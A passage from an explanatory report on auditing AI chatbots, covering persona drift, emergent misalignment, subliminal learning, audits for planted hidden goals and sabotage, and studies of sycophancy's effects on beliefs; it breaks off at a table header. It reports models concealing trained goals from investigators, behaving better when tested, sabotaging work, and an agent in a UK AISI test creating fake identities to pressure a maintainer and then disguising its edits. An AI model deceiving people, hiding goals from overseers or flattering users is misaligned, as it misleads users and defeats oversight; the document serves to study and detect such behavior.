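If the prompts are public, developers may train on them, on purpose or by accident. A model might also recognize a test and behave better than it does with users. Auditors can look for either problem by comparing test results with real conversations. OpenAI's sample of ChatGPT traffic allows this kind of comparison, as does Bisbee and colleagues' use of WildChat. If a chatbot flatters users in 2% of test conversations and 8% of similar real ones, the test is unreliable whatever the reason. The comparison wouldn't expose a model that was concealing a goal and behaved well in both settings. Detecting such a model takes a different kind of audit.

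## Watching for drift and for goals of the model's own

An output audit measures one version of a model, usually in short conversations. The results may not hold an hour into a conversation or after the next update, because the model's dispositions can change in both cases, which is called drift. An audit can also miss a goal that the model conceals. Catching these problems requires repeating the tests and sometimes examining the model's internal workings.

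### Drift within a conversation

A language model represents each fragment of text it processes as long lists of numbers called activations. To find a personality trait in these numbers, researchers have the model answer questions under a system prompt that calls for the trait and again under one that calls for its opposite, then subtract one set of average activations from the other. Chen and colleagues introduced these differences in 2025 as "persona vectors", for traits including sycophancy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait, and that developers can use the vectors to monitor a model as well as to change it.

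In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to a model's whole character. They had three open models (Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3) play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. They then subtracted the average across all roles from the average when the model answered as itself. The difference is a direction, the Assistant Axis, along which they could measure how far a model had moved from its usual helpful manner.

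They used it to follow simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with other AI models playing the users. The tested models stayed close to their usual manner when helping with code or writing. They drifted much further in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, across all three tested models and all three simulated users. The messages that caused the most drift included emotional confessions and demands that the model reflect on its own nature.

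In one conversation, a simulated user became convinced they had discovered a new theory of AI sentience and mentioned that family members were worried. Qwen, which had at first hedged about whether it was aware, replied, "You're not losing touch with reality. You're touching the edges of something real." An audit of only the model's first answers would have missed this change.

A model's position on the axis is a useful but imprecise warning of harmful answers. The further a model was from its usual manner on one turn, the more often it answered a harmful question on the next. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounts for roughly 15–27% of the variation. Playing an angel moved a model about as far as playing a demon, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon.

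A model's position seems to depend more on the user's latest message than on where the model was before, although the word "drift" suggests a gradual slide. The message's content explained 53–77% of the variation in the model's position in its next reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the position had changed. Ordinary questions can also bring a model back. In one conversation, Qwen played a dealer in inside information. After several questions about how to research investments, it returned to its normal range and refused the next harmful request about half the time.

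An investigator without access to the model's activations can check for drift by resending the message that produced a bad answer, both in a new conversation and after the full original history. If the bad answer appears only after the history, something earlier in the conversation contributed to it.

The operator's instructions can also lose their effect over a conversation. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Llama 2 drifted significantly from its assigned personality within eight rounds. According to Lu and colleagues, the researchers attributed this to the model giving less weight to its system prompt over time. A company that relies on one sentence in the system prompt to prevent flattery should therefore test it late in long conversations as well as at the start.

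Lu and colleagues also tried to stop drift while the model was writing, by setting a minimum position on the axis:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

Here *h* is the model's activations, *v* is the Assistant Axis, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the position along it and *τ* is the minimum. If *v* has length 1 and *τ* is 5, a position of 3 rises to 5 and a position of 7 doesn't change. Applying this minimum cut harmful responses to role-play prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. When the researchers replayed the conversation about AI sentience with the minimum in place, Qwen no longer encouraged the delusion.

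None of the three models is among the most capable, and real users may behave differently from simulated ones. The method also can't fix a fault in the model's usual behavior. If a model is already sycophantic at the start of a conversation, or its developer has trained it to favor one party, holding it to its normal position would preserve the problem.

### Narrow training that changes broad behavior

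A new version of a model can differ from the last in ways its developer didn't expect. The clearest examples come from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues discovered this when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws. The model then told users to electrocute themselves and advocated wiping out humanity in answers unrelated to programming, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*.

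*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that most of the broad misalignment caused by training on flawed code disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course. The purpose implied by the training examples seems to matter as well as their content.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measured this effect in three models, one fine-tuned only on medical data, one on financial data and one on sports data. Each model answered 168 questions from outside its field, giving eight answers per question. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the financial one 34.5% and the sports one 27.3%.

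These rates don't predict what an ordinary update would do, because researchers choose the training data to produce the effect. The original test also had only eight questions, and a different grader or cutoff can change the rates considerably.

Domingues and colleagues built a larger test with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception and sycophancy. They used it with eight open models and 13 training datasets, leaving out items on the same subject as the training. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a comparison model on the same prompts with good answers. These comparison models showed almost no misalignment, so fine-tuning on those subjects wasn't enough to cause it.

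They also found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could have very different faults. One might have become more deceptive and another more abusive. A developer who tracks a single misalignment score across versions could therefore miss a rise in sycophancy if another fault became less common at the same time.

Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it misaligned more broadly. One explanation is that the fine-tuning strengthens a harmful character the model had already learned. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero when a small set of internal directions associated with such characters was removed during fine-tuning. Adding those directions to a model that hadn't been fine-tuned raised its misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

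*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) disputes the idea that the model switches to an evil character. It found that a question was more likely to get an evil answer if the original model represented it similarly to the training data. Across 12 combinations of models and datasets, the average correlation between evilness and a question's distance from the training data in those representations was −0.73. Changing only the format of the training examples, for instance from requests for advice to requests for code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

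Li and colleagues also compared the internal directions associated with misalignment in different models. In one open model, bad medical and financial advice produced similar directions (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical), but bad medical advice and insecure code produced unrelated ones (−0.04). Both explanations could be partly right if some kinds of training data draw on the same harmful character and others don't.

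Whichever explanation is better, a developer can calculate the distance measure before fine-tuning, find the questions closest to the new training data and test those most heavily afterwards. Outsiders usually can't do this with a commercial model, because they have neither its activations nor its training data.

### Traits passed on through model-written data

Developers also train models on text written by other models, and this can pass on a trait even when the text doesn't mention it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. In their basic experiment, they told a "teacher" model to love a particular animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers, then trained a "student" model on them. When asked for its favorite animal, the student sometimes named the teacher's.

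*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied when this happens, using 10,000 number sequences per dataset. In one test, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals before training, and in 50.4% after training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher model. The 50.4% was measured with the same system prompt used in training. With no system prompt, the figure was only 12.9%.

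The LoRA in the title is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it trains a small addition to the model and leaves the original weights unchanged. Subliminal learning was strongest with additions of intermediate size and disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. They concluded that it is fragile and an unreliable way to pass on traits.

That is reassuring, but their experiments used open models. Cloud and colleagues had reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't publish the details of how that service trains models. A liking for wolves is also much simpler than a political loyalty, so the experiment doesn't establish that a loyalty would spread the same way.

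Someone checking the training data for propaganda wouldn't find anything suspicious in a list of numbers. Recording which model wrote the data would help, as would testing the student for the teacher's known faults. These tests need to include the product's system prompt, because an auditor who left it out in the wolf experiment would have missed most of the change.

### Auditing a model with a hidden goal

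Unlike drift, which can change a model in any direction, an agenda would push all users the same way, perhaps toward one country's interests or the model's own. Someone could plant an agenda during training, or training could produce one by accident, and users would have no way to tell which had happened.

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether investigators could find such a goal. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, researchers trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from reward models instead of doing what people wanted. They taught it that these reward models had 52 biases, all invented, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes whether or not it suited the dish. They then trained it to hide this goal when asked.

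Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had its weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages through the API and did not find it despite extensive efforts.

Researchers had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The concealment training had covered only the assistant's side of the conversation, so the simulated user sometimes revealed the objective. Researchers also used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features people can interpret, and found features related to the objective that were active even during innocent questions.

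Only one team was in the API group, so we can't be sure the difference in results came from access. But most outside auditors of commercial chatbots also have only API access, so their failure to find a hidden goal is weak evidence that there isn't one.

AI systems can now repeat such investigations many times. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI investigator with access to internal tools and training data found the same hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It often stuck to its first idea. Pooling the findings of many investigators raised the success rate to 42%. Success rates may be lower on an unfamiliar model, because the researchers had used this test while developing the investigator.

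In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 test models with 14 planted behaviors, most of which the models rarely admitted to. One behavior was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Another was skepticism about AI regulation, which appeared when the conversation turned to specific legislation.

Their AI investigator identified the planted behavior in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model. It succeeded in 58.0% of runs with the most effective tool, which used a second model to generate many varied openings for the test model to continue. Each run ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if any one was correct, which is a lenient standard. The average success rate on the models hardest to audit was 22.2%.

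The choice of test can matter a great deal. On one set of models, the investigator found the AI regulation behavior in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with them and in 15 of 16 with either of two other tools. An audit that asked only general questions about regulation might have missed the behavior for the same reason that chatting usually did.

Audits can also produce false alarms. When Sheshadri and colleagues altered models' activations to make them more honest, the models often confessed to faults they didn't have. A model's confession, like its other explanations of itself, can guide an investigation but needs to be checked.

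Averages can also hide a problem that the model doesn't conceal. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 conversations with each. Its summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur, because the other two behaved no worse on average than the harmless models. A human auditor read some of the highest-scoring conversations and correctly identified all five models within two hours.

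So an audit needs someone to read the worst conversations as well as compare the rates. But a model that hid its goal would be harder to catch than these sabotaging models, which had no training in concealment. One of them sometimes wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was sabotage.

### From a slanted answer to a changed opinion

Finding a slant doesn't tell us how much it changes the opinions of people who don't notice it. An experimenter can measure this by randomly assigning people to discuss an issue with a slanted or a neutral version of the same model, then comparing how much their opinions change.

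To test whether awareness of a slant protects people from it, researchers can warn a random half of the participants in advance. If the warned group's opinions move less, awareness gives some protection. This is better than asking participants afterwards whether they noticed the slant and studying only those who didn't, because people who already agree with a slant may be less likely to notice it, and their opinions have less room to move toward it. Either design needs many participants, because an effect too small to detect among 1,000 people could still matter for a popular chatbot.

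### Deception that nobody requested

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed a case in which an AI agent tried to deceive real people. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 attempts by agents to solve a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of these attempts, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

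In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

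The agent's willingness to deceive someone for an assigned goal is better described as a disposition than as channel misuse or an agenda of the model's own. No user had asked for the fake identities. The agent was trying to finish the task AISI had set, and AISI describes the deception as a by-product. The same disposition could serve whatever goal the next user sets.

The conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. But AISI notes that agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed.

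Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) involved unsanctioned actions. That rate isn't reliable even for this test, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. According to AISI's technical report, quoted by Willison, it is also uncertain how far the model recognized that it was acting against real people.

*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) studies a similar conflict in one open Qwen model, which had to choose between giving up a goal from its prompt and doing something harmful to protect it. The model was more likely to choose harm when the goal was more important and less likely when the harm was more severe. Together, these two factors explained over half of the variation in its choices. In the simulated office tasks, harmful actions were often rare because the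 model never reached a decision, not because it refused, so a low rate of harm in such a test doesn't by itself show that the model would refuse to do harm.

### Whether deployed models have agendas

Good evidence shows that deployed models can lean politically, as Grok did when it shifted right in 2025, though that direction came from the company. Good evidence also shows that researchers can plant a lasting loyalty or a concealed goal in a model. The AISI case shows that an agent can deceive people without instructions to do so.

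None of these experiments or incidents shows that a deployed model acquired a persistent political or self-serving agenda without anyone intending it. Researchers planted all the hidden goals, and the unsanctioned actions at AISI served an assigned task. AISI also reports no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. Treutlein and colleagues' results suggest that Anthropic would notice if a current Claude model were openly sabotaging the company, but they don't rule out a subtler or better-hidden goal.

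Anyone who claims that a model has an agenda of its own would first have to rule out sycophancy, the system prompt and a deliberate choice by the developer. Even then, the cause could be an ordinary bias in the training data. The evidence for a goal would be stronger if the model repeatedly found new ways to produce the same result when its usual way stopped working.

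## Whether flattery of individuals entrenches beliefs across a society

Sycophancy could change what a society believes even if no model has a political goal. The argument runs as follows:

1. Chatbots validate what users already think or do.
2. Validation changes what those users believe or choose.
3. These changes add up, and beliefs across the population become entrenched, meaning more confident, more extreme or less varied, and harder to correct.

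Researchers have counted validating answers and run experiments on individuals. The claim about whole populations rests mostly on mathematical models and simulations.

### How often chatbots endorse what users do

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They report that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". The figure is almost certainly a difference in percentage points, though the wording suggests a relative increase.

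The figure of about 49 is the average of results from three sets of messages. On 3,027 requests for advice, the models' average rate was 48 percentage points above the human rate of 39%. On 2,000 Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time and humans 0%. On 6,560 statements about harmful or irresponsible actions, the models' rate was 47%. The figure can't be an average of relative increases, because a relative increase from zero is undefined. For the advice requests, a rate 48 points above 39% is 87%, while a rate 48% higher would be about 58%.

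The 87% rate leaves out answers that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the user's action. For the typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 answers to advice requests took a clear side, so about a quarter of all the answers were explicit endorsements. The 0% for humans also reflects the study's design, because the researchers chose posts on which the community had gone against the poster. A human adviser picked at random would sometimes have sided with the poster.

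These caveats cast more doubt on the size of the gap than on its existence, because the models endorsed about half of the actions the Reddit community had condemned.

### What validation does to one person

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from Reddit and read an answer that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives.

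People who got the sycophantic answers felt more in the right, by 2.04 and 1.53 points on a seven-point scale for the imagined dilemmas and by 1.04 for the real conflicts. They were also less willing to apologize or make amends, by 1.45, 1.03 and 0.49 points. Telling participants that a human, rather than an AI, had written the answer made no significant difference to either result. Those who got the sycophantic answers also trusted them more and rated their likelihood of returning for similar advice 13% higher.

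It's harder to tell which version of the chatbot changed people's ratings. Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports that, in the live conversations, one version of GPT-4o was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other was told to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. The 1.04 points are therefore the difference between the ratings after approval and after condemnation. If people would have rated themselves 4 without a chatbot, approval might have raised that to 5 while condemnation had no effect, or condemnation might have lowered it to 3 while approval had no effect.

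Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that readers often took neutral answers as approval. A group that didn't use a chatbot would have avoided that problem. The experiments show that the stance of an answer affects how people judge their own conduct, but they don't show that using an ordinary chatbot leaves people worse off than using none.

Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, studied 3,285 people and four polarizing political issues. Short conversations with a chatbot told to be sycophantic made participants' attitudes more extreme and more certain, and participants rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic afterward. But standard models had no effect on political attitudes, according to the summary in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). So a company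 could build a chatbot that hardens political opinions, but these results don't show that standard chatbots do.

Batista and Griffiths (2026) did find an effect from a standard model. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, 557 people played a version of a psychologist's game from 1960. Players see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to work out the rule behind them. Most guess something like "goes up by two", but the rule in this version was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, players told a chatbot their guess and how sure they were, and the chatbot then gave them another sequence.

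| How the chatbot chose sequences | Players who found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Told to contradict the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Told to confirm the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Standard GPT-5.1, without instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Someone who guesses "goes up by two" and then sees 8, 10, 12 learns nothing about whether the guess is right, because that sequence fits both the guess and the real rule. A sequence such as 14, 2, 8 would have shown that the guess was wrong. Standard GPT-5.1 did about as badly as a version told to confirm every guess, and players who used it ended up slightly more confident in their wrong answers.

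In a fifth group, the chatbot praised players enthusiastically but had no instructions about sequences, and 11.8% found the rule. The examples people saw therefore seem to have mattered more than the praise.

The comparison with random sequences was exploratory, and more players in the random-sequence group dropped out before giving a final confidence rating (16.1%, against 1.8% in the confirming group). Dropouts can't easily explain such a large difference in confidence. A number puzzle is also very different from politics, as Batista and Griffiths point out, and people may hold political beliefs too firmly for three examples to affect them.

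### How selective agreement can mislead a careful reasoner

It's tempting to think that only gullible people would fall for this. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) tested that idea with a mathematical model in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. An ideal Bayesian is an imaginary person who changes her mind by exactly the amount that the rules of probability require. She is unsure whether, say, vaccines are safe, and each round of her conversation with a chatbot goes like this:

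1. She states an opinion. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that vaccines are safe, she has a 70% chance of saying so.
2. The chatbot obtains two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing toward the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot mentions one fact. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one picks the fact that best supports what she just said.
4. She updates her belief, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

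Suppose that vaccines are safe, and that the chatbot is always sycophantic but never lies. If she says they're dangerous, it can find a fact that supports her unless both facts point toward safety, which happens 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, so she hears a misleading fact the other 64%. If she says they're safe, she hears an accurate fact 84% of the time. When she's evenly torn, she hears an accurate fact 60% of the time on average, the same as from an impartial chatbot.

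But three misleading facts in a row early on would lower her belief in the truth from 50% to 23%. She would then usually say that vaccines are dangerous, so 53% of the facts the sycophantic chatbot gave her would be misleading. With an impartial chatbot, 60% of the facts would still be accurate, and she would probably come to believe the truth. The sycophantic one tends to move her further from it, although every fact is true and the chatbot has no aim of convincing her of anything.

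Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. This was very rare with an impartial chatbot. It was more common when even a tenth of the answers were sycophantic, and it happened in half of conversations when every answer was sycophantic and the chatbot could invent facts. Restricting the chatbot to true facts lowered the rate, but it stayed higher than with the impartial chatbot.

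Warning the user also helped but didn't solve the problem. A warned user could work out that a very sycophantic chatbot was unreliable and stop learning from it. A moderately sycophantic chatbot was harder to spot and still misled her more often than an impartial one did. Presenting true facts selectively misled warned users even more effectively than inventing false ones, probably because it leaves fewer signs in the pattern of answers.

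The model's main omission is any source of information besides the chatbot. The user never reads a newspaper, talks to a doctor or notices that her vaccinated friends are fine, and any of these could interrupt the spiral. The result is best read as showing that false certainty doesn't require bad reasoning, but it doesn't measure how many real users become falsely certain.

### A sycophantic chatbot that drew people together

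Conlon and Schwardmann ran the experiment that most directly challenges the argument. In March 2026 they recruited 1,510 Americans and gave each of them ten of 30 tasks taken from earlier economics research. The tasks included investing money, forecasting a company's earnings, sharing cash with a stranger and rating a policy that would raise both incomes and prices.

Participants read about a task and said which way they were leaning. They then either decided immediately or first discussed the decision with a chatbot for about three minutes. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and in some conversations it had instructions to help participants feel confident in their leaning.

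The researchers checked that the ordinary version was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the participant's leaning than one that opposed it, and 62% of the arguments it raised were supportive. They also sent the opening messages to 54 other models. All 54 gave more supporting than opposing arguments, and about two-thirds were less sycophantic than the version in the experiment.

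Even so, the conversations moved people away from their initial leanings. Without a chatbot, the average choices of people leaning in opposite directions were 1.03 standard deviations apart. A standard deviation measures how widely the choices on a task normally vary. The ordinary chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, and people on both sides moved by similar amounts. The estimated gap shrank on 25 of the 30 tasks. The clearest exception was how much people would pay for two bags of coffee.

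Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% predicted the opposite, that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further apart. For three yes-or-no tasks, the survey asked about certainty rather than the choice itself. The reduction on that measure was smaller, at 0.13 standard deviations, but still contrary to what most experts had predicted.

The chatbot seems to have helped by telling people things they hadn't considered. On tasks with a correct answer, people's errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations. Extra thinking time is a less likely explanation, because the effects weren't larger on tasks where people thought longer.

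Sycophancy still had some harmful effects. When the chatbot had instructions to build confidence, 77% of its arguments were supportive, and the gap between the two sides was almost the same as without a chatbot. This chatbot also made participants more certain than the ordinary version did, but reduced their errors less. Confidence grew faster than accuracy, which is a milder form of what Batista and Griffiths found.

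### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the conflict arises because the experiments compared different things. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with condemnation, Batista and Griffiths compared a standard chatbot with one that supplied ideal evidence, and Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot with no chatbot. A chatbot can be worse than one that supplies ideal evidence and still be better than no chatbot.

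The same point helps explain why the studies disagree about what users like. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the sycophantic version to one that told them they had behaved badly. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants slightly preferred a sycophantic chatbot to an even more sycophantic one. People may like being agreed with up to a point that current chatbots have already reached.

The subject matter differed too. Someone dividing a budget between two goods has little pride invested in the answer, and can accept a correction without admitting they hurt anyone. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that sycophancy may do more harm when a decision involves identity or ego. They also measured choices, while most of the other experiments measured beliefs and intentions, and a person can become more certain of being right without choosing differently.

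The amount of useful information in the answers may matter most. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, 38% of the ordinary chatbot's arguments went against the participant, so participants could learn from them. In the live conversations about personal conflicts, the sycophantic version raised the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its replies. In the number game, GPT-5.1 gave players sequences that fitted their guesses, so they had little to learn from.

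Finally, an average can hide a minority who are misled. In Chandra and colleagues' model, a truthful chatbot that is sycophantic half the time gives an evenly torn user supporting facts in 62% of rounds, which happens to match Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot. The comparison is rough, because arguments about a budget aren't the same as facts about vaccines. At that level of sycophancy, most of the facts a user hears are accurate unless her belief in the truth has already fallen below about 8%. The model therefore predicts that most people will learn something and a few will end up badly mistaken. Those few would barely change an average over three-minute conversations, and three minutes may be too short for anyone to become that mistaken.

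So an ordinary chatbot probably doesn't make most people more extreme when they consult it briefly about a practical decision. The case for harm is stronger when its answers leave out the other side, especially in personal conflicts. None of these experiments followed people through months of conversations with the same chatbot, where Chandra and colleagues' model would predict the most trouble.

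### How a shared chatbot could lock in a belief

A society's beliefs could also become entrenched because its members and its chatbots learn from each other. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) call this "lock-in" in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. Developers train models on what people write and prefer, the models influence users, and developers train new models on what those users then write and prefer. If everyone treats the recycled opinions as new evidence, they count them repeatedly.

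In their mathematical model, one AI and *N* − 1 people are trying to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps making imperfect measurements and combines them with the AI's estimate, and the AI combines everyone's estimates. People don't talk to each other. Two quantities describe trust:

- *λ*₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's stated confidence.
- *λ*₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's stated confidence.

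A weight of 1 means treating the other's estimate as being as reliable as stated, and a weight of 0.1 means treating it as a tenth as reliable.

The condition for lock-in comes from following confidence around the loop. Suppose the AI's confidence rises by one unit. Each person's confidence then rises by *λ*₂. The AI takes in *λ*₁ times that increase from each of *N* − 1 people, so its own confidence rises again by:

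(*N* − 1) × *λ*₁ × *λ*₂

The original unit has come back multiplied by this product, even though no new evidence has entered. If the product is less than 1, the echo fades with each trip, and new measurements eventually outweigh it. If it's more than 1, the echo grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates only at a steady rate, so new measurements count for less and less. The group then settles permanently on whatever its early evidence suggested.

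With *N* = 101, a small change in trust is enough to cross the line:

| Trust in each direction | Product | Size of the echo after ten trips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 100 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81 | 0.12 |
| 0.11 | 100 × 0.11 × 0.11 = 1.21 | 6.7 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that above the threshold the group is certain to converge on a false belief. This is correct, but an estimate counts as false if it isn't exactly right, so the group can still end up close to the truth. In the example with trust of 0.11, each round of measurements counts about 1.1 times as much as the next. The final estimate is about as good as an average of 2,100 measurements, and would typically miss by only 2% of one person's usual error. The danger is greater if the early evidence misled everyone in the same direction, because later evidence could no longer correct the error.

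The threshold may also be harder to cross than it looks with millions of users, where even tiny amounts of trust would seem to guarantee lock-in. Qiu and colleagues note that people give each individual's opinion less weight as a group grows, and a developer's training process may do the same. Suppose the AI gives all its users together a fixed total weight *c*, so that *λ*₁ = *c*/(*N* − 1). The number of users then cancels out, and the condition becomes *cλ*₂ > 1. Lock-in then depends on how much the AI relies on its users as a group and how much they rely on it, and nobody has measured either quantity for a real chatbot in these experiments.

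The model also leaves out things that would weaken the loop, including fact-checking and training that doesn't depend on human opinion. For example, a developer can reward an AI system for solving a math problem correctly, whatever its users think the answer is.

### What simulations and usage data add

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had GPT-4.1-Nano play 100 people with opinions from a Reddit debating forum, along with an authority that summarized those opinions and reported back. On the legacy of the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the opinions began in two camps and became almost identical after 200 rounds. This illustrates how lock-in could look, but it's weak evidence about people because the same small model played everyone and the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority.

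Their evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They found that the variety of concepts in users' messages to GPT models fell suddenly after the release of some new versions and stayed lower. They describe this as the first real-world evidence of a feedback loop that reinforces users' beliefs.

The drops in variety fit the lock-in hypothesis but don't establish it. A new version can attract different users or encourage different tasks, and either could reduce the variety of messages without changing anyone's mind. If many people start using a model to fix code, they'll mention fewer concepts, but their views on religion may be as diverse as before. There was also no comparison group that kept using the old version over the same period. In some cases variety increased, which Qiu and colleagues suggest may be because users had learned to do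 more with the models.

### One shared opinion or many hardened ones

Writers who worry about AI and belief sometimes cite sycophancy and lock-in together, but the two mechanisms predict opposite patterns.

| | Sycophancy toward each user | Lock-in through a shared model |
|---|---|---|
| What the answers reflect | That user's own opinion | The pooled opinions of all users |
| Confidence | Rises | Rises |
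| Differences between people | Grow | Shrink |
| Average opinion | May not move at all | Stops responding to new evidence |

If 100 people rate a policy from 0 to 10, half at 4 and half at 6, a chatbot that flatters each of them might move their ratings to 3 and 7. If it instead teaches everyone the pooled opinion, they might all move to 5. The average is 5 in every case, so a poll that reported only the average would miss both changes. If the effects of flattery and pooling were equally strong, the ratings could stay at 4 and 6 while everyone became more certain of their own, and even a poll that reported the spread would not show that increase in certainty.

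Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that when a sycophantic chatbot gives rational users examples drawn from their own guesses, the population's average belief doesn't change, but each person grows more certain of their initial guess. If 60% of people start by guessing one rule and 40% another, they end up as two confident groups, still about 60% and 40% of the population.

Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together. That is reassuring about polarization, but it is also what someone worried about lock-in would expect, because a model that gives everyone similar arguments should make their choices more alike. On tasks with a right answer, people made smaller errors, so the convergence was probably an improvement. On questions of taste or morality, the experiment can't show whether people were better informed or had just become more similar.

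Personalization could connect the two mechanisms. Qiu and colleagues note that a chatbot tailored to each user would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. In their model, a single user with a personal AI has *N* = 2, so the condition becomes *λ*₁*λ*₂ > 1. If the user counts the AI's estimates at half their stated confidence, the AI would have to count the user's at more than double to meet it. An impartial adviser wouldn't do that, but an extremely sycophantic one would, and a chatbot with a long memory of the user's opinions might come close. Each user's beliefs could then lock in separately, leaving the population with many fixed opinions instead of one.

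### How to measure the effect on a society

Adding up experiments on individuals wouldn't settle which pattern is happening. People who use chatbots also talk to people who don't, and friends may correct a flattered user's mistake or adopt it. A direct test would need to randomize whole communities that have little contact with each other, such as schools or workplaces.

Some communities would get a company's usual chatbot, some would get a version that gives the same facts but agrees with users less, and some would get access only after the study. The researchers would follow everyone for at least a year, including people who never open the chatbot. They would ask people what they believe about matters of fact and value, how certain they are, and what they think their neighbors believe. They would also give people good evidence against some of their opinions and measure how much they changed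 their minds, because a popular belief may still be easy to correct.

The study would have to be large, since it would need to detect a change in how widely opinions vary as well as in the average. If opinions follow a bell curve and people answer independently, detecting a 5% change in the standard deviation with 80% probability takes about 3,100 people in each group. People in the same community influence each other, so the study would need more people than that.

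Testing for lock-in would also require control over training. A developer could train one version of a model on feedback from its regular users and another on feedback from people who rarely use chatbots. If the loop is real, the first version should move more than the second toward opinions that earlier models had spread. Outsiders can't run this test, because only the developer can choose whose feedback goes into the next model. But if companies released new versions region by region in random order, outside researchers could still learn something by surveying the regions that were waiting.

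## Matching the remedy to the source

A company that finds its chatbot flattering or misleading people cannot wait for a year-long study of whole communities before it acts. The first action can be rough, because it only has to limit the harm while investigators confirm the source of the behavior. The lasting fix takes longer and depends more on identifying that source correctly.

| Source | First action | Lasting fix | Who has to make it | Check that it worked |
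|---|---|---|---|---|
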